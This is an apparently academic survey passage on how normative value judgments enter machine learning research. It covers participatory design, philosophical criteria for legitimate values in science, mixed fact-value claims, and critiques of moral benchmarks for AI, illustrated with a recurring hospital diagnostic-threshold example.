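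In a critical technical practice, researchers keep building systems while questioning what their field takes for granted. Agre thought this required "a split identity", because the two activities have different standards. Colleagues tended to treat Agre's criticism as a proposal for a new kind of program and ignore the broader argument about how the field thought. Agre's main target was a view of how people act, which is not in itself a value judgment. But the same method could help a researcher ask why a diagnostic program should imitate doctors' past decisions when it could aim to improve patients' health.

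### Working with social scientists and the people affected

Working with people from other disciplines can give researchers some of the distance from their own field that Agre had to find alone. Markus and colleagues found that teams that include social scientists or humanities scholars ask societal research questions more often. This doesn't show that the collaborators caused the difference, because researchers who already want to study society are more likely to invite them.

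Peer review can also undo some of the benefit. One researcher told Nishi and colleagues that reviewers had focused on one aspect of a paper and missed the larger picture, so its authors cut that aspect and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists. A social scientist might likewise persuade a team to discuss a value judgment, and the team might then remove the discussion to satisfy reviewers.

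Participation can go further when the people affected help decide what the system should do. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues describe a project with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. They asked donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations how the charity should allocate donations. Participants compared possible recipients or wrote their own rules, so they could decide how much weight to give a shorter journey relative to greater poverty. The program then combined their rankings using the Borda count. Participants therefore helped set the objective, although the researchers chose the voting rule.

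Most participation seems to be more limited. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues examined published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that developers mostly consulted people on narrow questions and seldom gave them control over a project's purpose. In the hospital example, developers might ask patients whether an on-screen message is clear, but not whether they want a program to decide whom the doctor sees first. The answers could improve the message, but presenting them as patients' approval of the program would be misleading.

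A small panel can also miss an important objection. If 10% of patients have a particular concern, a random panel of five has a 59% chance of including none of them. The hospital could recruit patients who are likely to be worse off, but it would first have to identify them. Those with the most to lose may also be too ill or busy to attend.

Whether participation is token depends partly on what the participants could have changed. If patients can make the hospital use a different threshold or abandon the program, their objections matter even if the developers disagree. Patients may still disagree with each other. Some might accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case, while others who have had a needless biopsy might not.

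## How a normative assumption can be justified

Patients who help to set a diagnostic program's threshold may still disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. To settle this by argument, they need some idea of what counts as a good reason for a value judgment. Many philosophers think science can't avoid such judgments, so they now ask which ones may legitimately influence it. In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) named this question after the older problem of telling science from pseudoscience.

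### Five ways to judge a value's influence

Suppose a hospital's program estimates each patient's risk of a disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick. If the program flags everyone whose risk is above 10%, it misses 10 sick patients and raises 80 false alarms. If the threshold is 50%, it misses 40 and raises 30 false alarms. The developers choose 10% because they think a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

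Suppose the company that makes the program also sells follow-up tests. It too chooses a 10% threshold, but because the hospital will then order 170 tests instead of 90. Many people would object to the company's reason but not to the developers', even though the threshold is the same.

Holman and Wilholt sort proposed solutions into five types, and *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* applies these types to machine learning. The table shows how the two reasons would be judged under each type.

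| Strategy | What makes a value's influence legitimate | Wanting to find disease | Wanting to sell tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiological | It is the right value | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
| Consequentialist | It has good effects | Depends on the effects of a 10% threshold | The same, because the threshold is the same |
| Functionalist | It plays a permitted role in reasoning | Legitimate | Legitimate |
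| Coordinative | It fits what other people expect or have agreed to | Legitimate if doctors know the threshold and accept the reason | Illegitimate if the company hides its interest |
| Systemic | The research community can criticise and correct it | Depends on who can challenge the threshold | Depends on who can challenge the threshold |

The axiological strategy gives grounds to condemn the company but not to choose the developers' threshold, since finding disease and avoiding needless biopsies both protect health. *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem* (Resnik and Elliott, 2023) adds that people disagree deeply about values such as social justice. Scientists who tie their work to one side may lose the trust of the other.

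According to *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, the most common consequentialist view in machine learning allows any value that doesn't reduce a model's performance. If performance means accuracy, this view would reject the 10% threshold, which lowers accuracy from 93% to 91%. The hospital could judge the threshold by its effect on patients' health instead. But to compare 30 more sick patients found with 50 more false alarms, it would have to know how bad each kind of mistake is, which is the judgment it wants to justify.

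Heather Douglas's proposal, the best-known functionalist one, allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough but not to serve as evidence. Developers may therefore lower the threshold because missed cases are harmful, but they may not report an 8% risk as 12% to get a patient seen. Resnik and Elliott object that this permits too much, because companies have designed studies to favour their own products without treating profit as evidence, and most people would call that illegitimate.

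Coordinative strategies pose a dilemma. A single conventional threshold for every hospital will suit some patients badly, but if each hospital sets its own, a doctor who moves between them may misread what a flag means. Systemic strategies depend on critics having enough power. Resnik and Elliott give the example of a chemical company that can pay for ten studies of its product's safety when the government can afford only one.

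They conclude that no single criterion will work, and propose judging research by 18 norms, including honesty, transparency and consultation with the people it affects. *No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”?* (2022) also doubts that one strategy can suit every kind of scientific advice. Under the 18 norms, the hospital could rightly complain if the company hid its interest in selling tests. But the norms don't show that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because honest developers who consulted everyone could still decide it is five times as bad.

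### Adequacy for purpose

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes that any of these strategies should, at a minimum, lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose. The idea comes from the philosopher Wendy Parker, who argued that scientists should judge a model by whether people can use it to achieve a particular aim. Whether they can depends on how well the model fits the thing it represents, its users, the method they follow and the background circumstances. For example, an accurate diagnostic program can fail if doctors trust it too much or if patients are afraid of it.

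The test can rule out some normative assumptions. The paper argues that equal outcomes across groups may be a bad aim in medical diagnosis, because some diseases are more common in some groups. It also discusses a recruitment tool that rates the sentiment of applicants' CVs. The tool rates "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and an interest in a software development role as neutral. Even if it detects positive language perfectly, a university that wants good programmers has little reason to use it.

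But the purpose needs justifying too. A 10% threshold is adequate if the purpose is to sell follow-up tests. The paper accepts that people should reject some purposes outright, and gives the example of chatbots that act out violent and illegal sex. The test of adequacy can't show what is wrong with that purpose, since a chatbot might serve it very well.

One way to justify a normative assumption is to look for the reason behind it, then the reason behind that, until you reach a value that people hold for its own sake. *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) applies this method to the choice medical imaging researchers face between adapting a large pretrained model and training their own. For example, researchers may want a model they can explain because doctors will trust it more.

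This can turn a dispute about values into one about facts. If a doctor dislikes false alarms only because they might discourage patients from coming back, the hospital can check whether they do. But a fundamental value doesn't always favour one option. Baxter and Germani find that concern for the environment counts both for and against adapting an existing large model, because adapting it saves energy in training but running it uses more. Their method also doesn't show which fundamental values people ought to hold.

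### Claims that mix facts and values

Some factual claims can't be tested until someone makes a value judgment. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls these *mixed claims*. They state a cause or correlation, but the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim because researchers must decide what well-being is before they can measure it. "The program improves patients' health" is also mixed if measuring health means weighing a longer life against pain and anxiety.

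The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep value judgments out of science. Under his approach, scientists would rewrite mixed claims as conditional ones, such as "If well-being is satisfaction with life, long commutes reduce it." Alexandrova replies that there are too many definitions of well-being to study them all, and that value judgments recur throughout a study. Leaving these judgments to others would also waste what scientists have learned. Psychologists who know how growing up in an institution affects orphans have good reason to think that attachment matters to a child's well-being. Similarly, a doctor who has treated complications from needless biopsies knows something about how bad a false alarm can be.

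Conditional claims work better for the hospital's threshold than for "health", because a single number can express much of the disagreement about the threshold, while people can define health in many ways.

In *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, Lewens (2025) argues that letting values support a conclusion isn't just wishful thinking, because a good ethical argument has to meet standards of its own. For example, a company that wants to sell more tests can't show that false alarms are harmless by wishing they were.

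Alexandrova identifies two dangers in mixed claims. *Inattention* means that researchers don't notice their value judgments, and *imposition* means that they apply values which the people they study have good reason to reject. Three rules address these dangers:

1. Bring out the value judgments in the methods and measures.
2. Check whether the conclusion stays the same when people disagree about those values.
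3. If it changes, consult the relevant parties.

Suppose people at the hospital give different estimates of how bad a missed case is, ranging from 3 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The 10% threshold does less harm than the 50% threshold whenever this ratio is above 5/3, so everyone can agree to reject 50%. But the best threshold is 25% for someone who says 3 and about 5% for someone who says 20. The second rule therefore settles the choice between 10% and 50% but not the exact threshold.

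Alexandrova's example of a conclusion that fails the second rule comes from a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton. They found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth promotes well-being therefore depends on which one researchers measure.

For the third rule, Alexandrova describes how Britain's Office for National Statistics consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 about measuring national well-being. The office asked whether its proposed list was complete and whether it balanced subjective and objective measures well. The final version included happiness and life satisfaction alongside life expectancy and education. Alexandrova suggests going further with *deliberative polls*, in which researchers, policymakers and a representative sample of the people affected discuss the options before deciding.

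Alexandrova argues that values which survive open scrutiny deserve some trust, at least from people whose views were heard. That trust is a reason to accept a measure for public use, even for someone who would have preferred another. Alexandrova doesn't claim that well-being is whatever the participants say it is.

The British example partly avoided the problem by including as many items as was practical. But the list alone doesn't show whether the country is better off if life expectancy rises while life satisfaction falls. A hospital that needs one threshold can't include everyone's answer. It must also decide whom to consult and how to settle the threshold if they still disagree, and both choices involve values. Alexandrova admits that deliberative polls are expensive and may not achieve much, but thinks it would be wrong not to try.

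### From "people judge this fair" to "this is fair"

A survey is a cheaper way to consult the public. Cooper criticises Srivastava and colleagues for treating the fairness measure that best matches people's views as the most appropriate one. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

- Most people judge measure M to be fair for decisions of this kind.
- If most people judge a measure to be fair for some kind of decision, it is the right measure to use.
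- Therefore M is the right measure to use.

A survey can support the opening premise, but the connecting premise needs a separate argument. That argument might be that people are good judges of fairness. If each person is right 55% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right over 99.9% of the time. But if a common prejudice means that each person is right only 45% of the time, those figures fall to 16% and less than 0.1%. Cooper's objection that people can be quite unfair is therefore serious, and surveying more people doesn't answer it because a larger majority can be more likely to be wrong.

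Few people would accept the implications of defining fairness as whatever most people judge to be fair. The majority could never be mistaken, so refusing loans to Black neighbourhoods would have been fair wherever most people approved of it, and anyone who called it unfair would have been wrong by definition.

The democratic argument doesn't require people to be good judges. People disagree about fairness, but a court or public agency has to apply some rule to everyone. If nobody has a special right to impose their own view, everyone affected should have an equal say. This fits the reason Srivastava and colleagues give, that algorithms affect people's lives.

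However, this argument shows that an agency may have the right to use M, not that M is fair. Someone who loses a vote can accept the result and keep arguing that the law is unjust.

Justifying a normative assumption democratically requires more than a survey. Democracies usually allow public debate before a vote, let the losing side try again, and protect some rights from the majority. People who answer a researcher's questions may not know that anyone will treat their answers as a decision.

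The result also depends on whom the researchers ask. Suppose a bank surveys 1,000 people about two measures, M and N. Of the 100 who want a loan, 80 prefer N and 20 prefer M. Of the other 900, 540 prefer M. M wins with 560 votes, although most of the people who want a loan oppose it. Cooper suggests giving more weight to the community that a decision affects most. This helps when a decision mainly affects one group, but a court's decision to release someone before trial affects both defendants and possible victims of crime.

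Surveys can still show which measures people would find intolerable, and Cooper describes this as one purpose of the research. A developer could use that information without concluding that the most popular measure is fair.

### Whether a benchmark can measure moral behaviour

The problem is harder when developers want to score an AI system's moral judgment, because every label in the test is then a value judgment. The Moral Machine experiment was an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for example its passengers or pedestrians. Researchers could score a model by how often it agrees with the majority. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no such benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical.

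They argue that treating the game's answers as correct assumes that popular choices are right, since the game records what people say they would prefer. They also argue that philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between principles, not to have agreed answers. For example, some utilitarians would push a person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, while a follower of Kant would refuse to use someone as a means. Finally, they note that philosophers dispute whether moral questions have objectively correct answers.

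LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if such answers existed, because it can't cover every situation. Suppose a dangerous kind of request occurs once in a million conversations. A test on 10,000 random conversations has about a 1% chance of including it, but a chatbot that has a billion conversations will receive it about 1,000 times.

This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety, but it also applies to medical benchmarks, which can still be informative. The point about dilemmas applies only to benchmarks made of dilemmas. A test could instead ask whether a doctor may lie to a patient to sell a needless operation. The main question is therefore what makes a moral label correct, which is a question in *metaethics*, the study of the nature of moral claims.

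| View | What makes "this is wrong" correct | What a benchmark could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | A moral fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks | Moral accuracy, if the labels match the facts |
| Relativism | The standards of a particular society or group | Agreement with that group's standards |
| Proceduralism | A fair process of reasoning or discussion would support it | Agreement with the results of such a process |

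A realist can accept a moral benchmark but must explain how its creators know the right answers. The creators could begin with cases on which the main moral theories agree, such as cruelty for fun. A relativist can also accept a benchmark if its creators say whose standards they use. A proceduralist would ask how people arrived at the labels, and would trust a deliberative poll more than an online game.

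Other philosophers deny that moral claims can be true. If they are right, a benchmark can measure agreement with someone's attitudes but not moral truth.

LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics would be impossible if moral realism were false. That conclusion is too strong if it means that no score could be useful. Correct French depends on how people use the language, yet researchers can still test translations into French. LaCroix and Luccioni could reply that a test based on social standards measures conformity, not ethics. They recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because researchers then have to say whose values they mean. The disagreement is partly about what to call the score, but the name matters if a company advertises its model as ethical.

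Researchers still build and use moral benchmarks. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that these benchmarks take labels and scenarios from moral theories, crowds of annotators, and a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a training method raised one small model's accuracy from 67% to 96% on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a widely used benchmark. Accuracy here means agreement with the benchmark's recorded verdicts, so whether the higher score makes the model more ethical depends on what justifies those verdicts.

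Some researchers answer the critics by testing reasons as well as verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that people and models give for their answers to questions adapted from ETHICS. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object that many tests point out the morally important details in advance, and that few check whether a model notices when it needs more information. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also criticise tests that mainly check whether a model's judgments match people's.

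*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) scores a model's reasoning against criteria that people have written for each scenario. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a post of the same name, say the aim is to distinguish coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance.

This partly solves the problem of ground truth, because people who disagree about a verdict may agree about what is relevant to it. Suppose the hospital asks a chatbot how to set its threshold. Two doctors might want different thresholds but agree that a good answer should mention delayed treatment, needless biopsies and what patients want. A benchmark could check for all three without requiring a particular threshold. It would still assume that these considerations matter, and a chatbot could mention them all but give bad advice.

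*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that an expert's reasoning doesn't work as the standard for people with different values, and proposes measuring structural conditions instead. Coherence, for example, can be tested with fewer moral assumptions, but it is weaker evidence, because a model that always puts profit before health could be perfectly coherent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) makes a related point in its title, and reports that rewarding models for their own moral arguments makes them decisive but easily swayed.

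Results also depend on the test. MoReBench found that models' moral reasoning was still limited, while *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models match or exceed human experts at identifying morally relevant facts and weighing considerations. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions.

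Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities share part of the critics' concern. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they argue in a *Nature* paper that current tests do not prove moral competence. They think better tests are possible, and necessary before people rely on a model for decisions such as allocating organs for transplant. Such tests could show that a model takes account of the right medical facts and the considerations that a transplant service has approved. The service would still have to defend its choice of considerations to the patients on its waiting list.

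### Testing the critics' premises

Critics of machine learning also make normative assumptions, and the same questions apply to those assumptions. LaCroix and Luccioni call it ethically problematic to use AI to change women's clothes in photographs to miniskirts, because this perpetuates sexist stereotypes. This is a moral claim, though one many people would accept. If researchers can't label an action wrong until philosophers settle whether moral facts exist, critics can't call a research task wrong either. LaCroix and Luccioni could reasonably answer that they are appealing to values their readers share, but benchmark creators can defend their least controversial labels in the same way.

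Cooper uses the dispute over affirmative action to show that public opinion can't settle what is fair. But Cooper also calls the phrase "fair affirmative action" arguably redundant, because the policy aims at fairer outcomes. Opponents would say that a policy can aim at fairness and still be unfair. Cooper therefore needs an independent argument for the policy, such as one about correcting unequal opportunities.

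A more influential premise is that concentrated power is wrong. It helps explain why Birhane and colleagues, and Dotan and Milli, object to research that favours organisations with large computers. LaCroix and Luccioni likewise argue that the emphasis on performance disadvantages researchers in countries without such resources.

Alexandrova's rules can help examine this premise. "Machine learning research concentrates power" is a mixed claim if "power" means an objectionable kind of control, but not if it means only a large share of computers. Critics should therefore say which they mean. They can also use the functionalist strategy to check their reasoning, since disliking powerful companies is not evidence that a particular method benefits those companies.

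The next step is to check whether people with different values would accept the premise. An egalitarian may object to any large inequality of power. A libertarian may accept one that arises from free exchange, and someone worried about dangerous AI may prefer a few developers whom governments can watch closely. But all three have reasons to object to power that nobody can challenge. The libertarian may fear coercion, and the third may fear that a developer will hide its mistakes. The narrower premise that unaccountable power is wrong is therefore easier to defend.

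Consulting the people affected could also change the conclusion. Baxter and Germani think that large pretrained models currently help researchers in poorer countries more than they hold them back, because adapting a model takes less data and effort than building one. They also warn that these researchers could come to depend on whichever country hosts the models. A researcher might welcome access to a model and still object that its owner can withdraw that access at any time.

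LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, puts more emphasis on this kind of control. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, rather than whether it has the correct values, and wants institutions that let affected communities contest the answers. This proposal itself assumes that people should have some say in decisions that affect them. A hospital that accepts this assumption would let patients challenge the 10% threshold, but would still have to decide whether their objections justified changing it.
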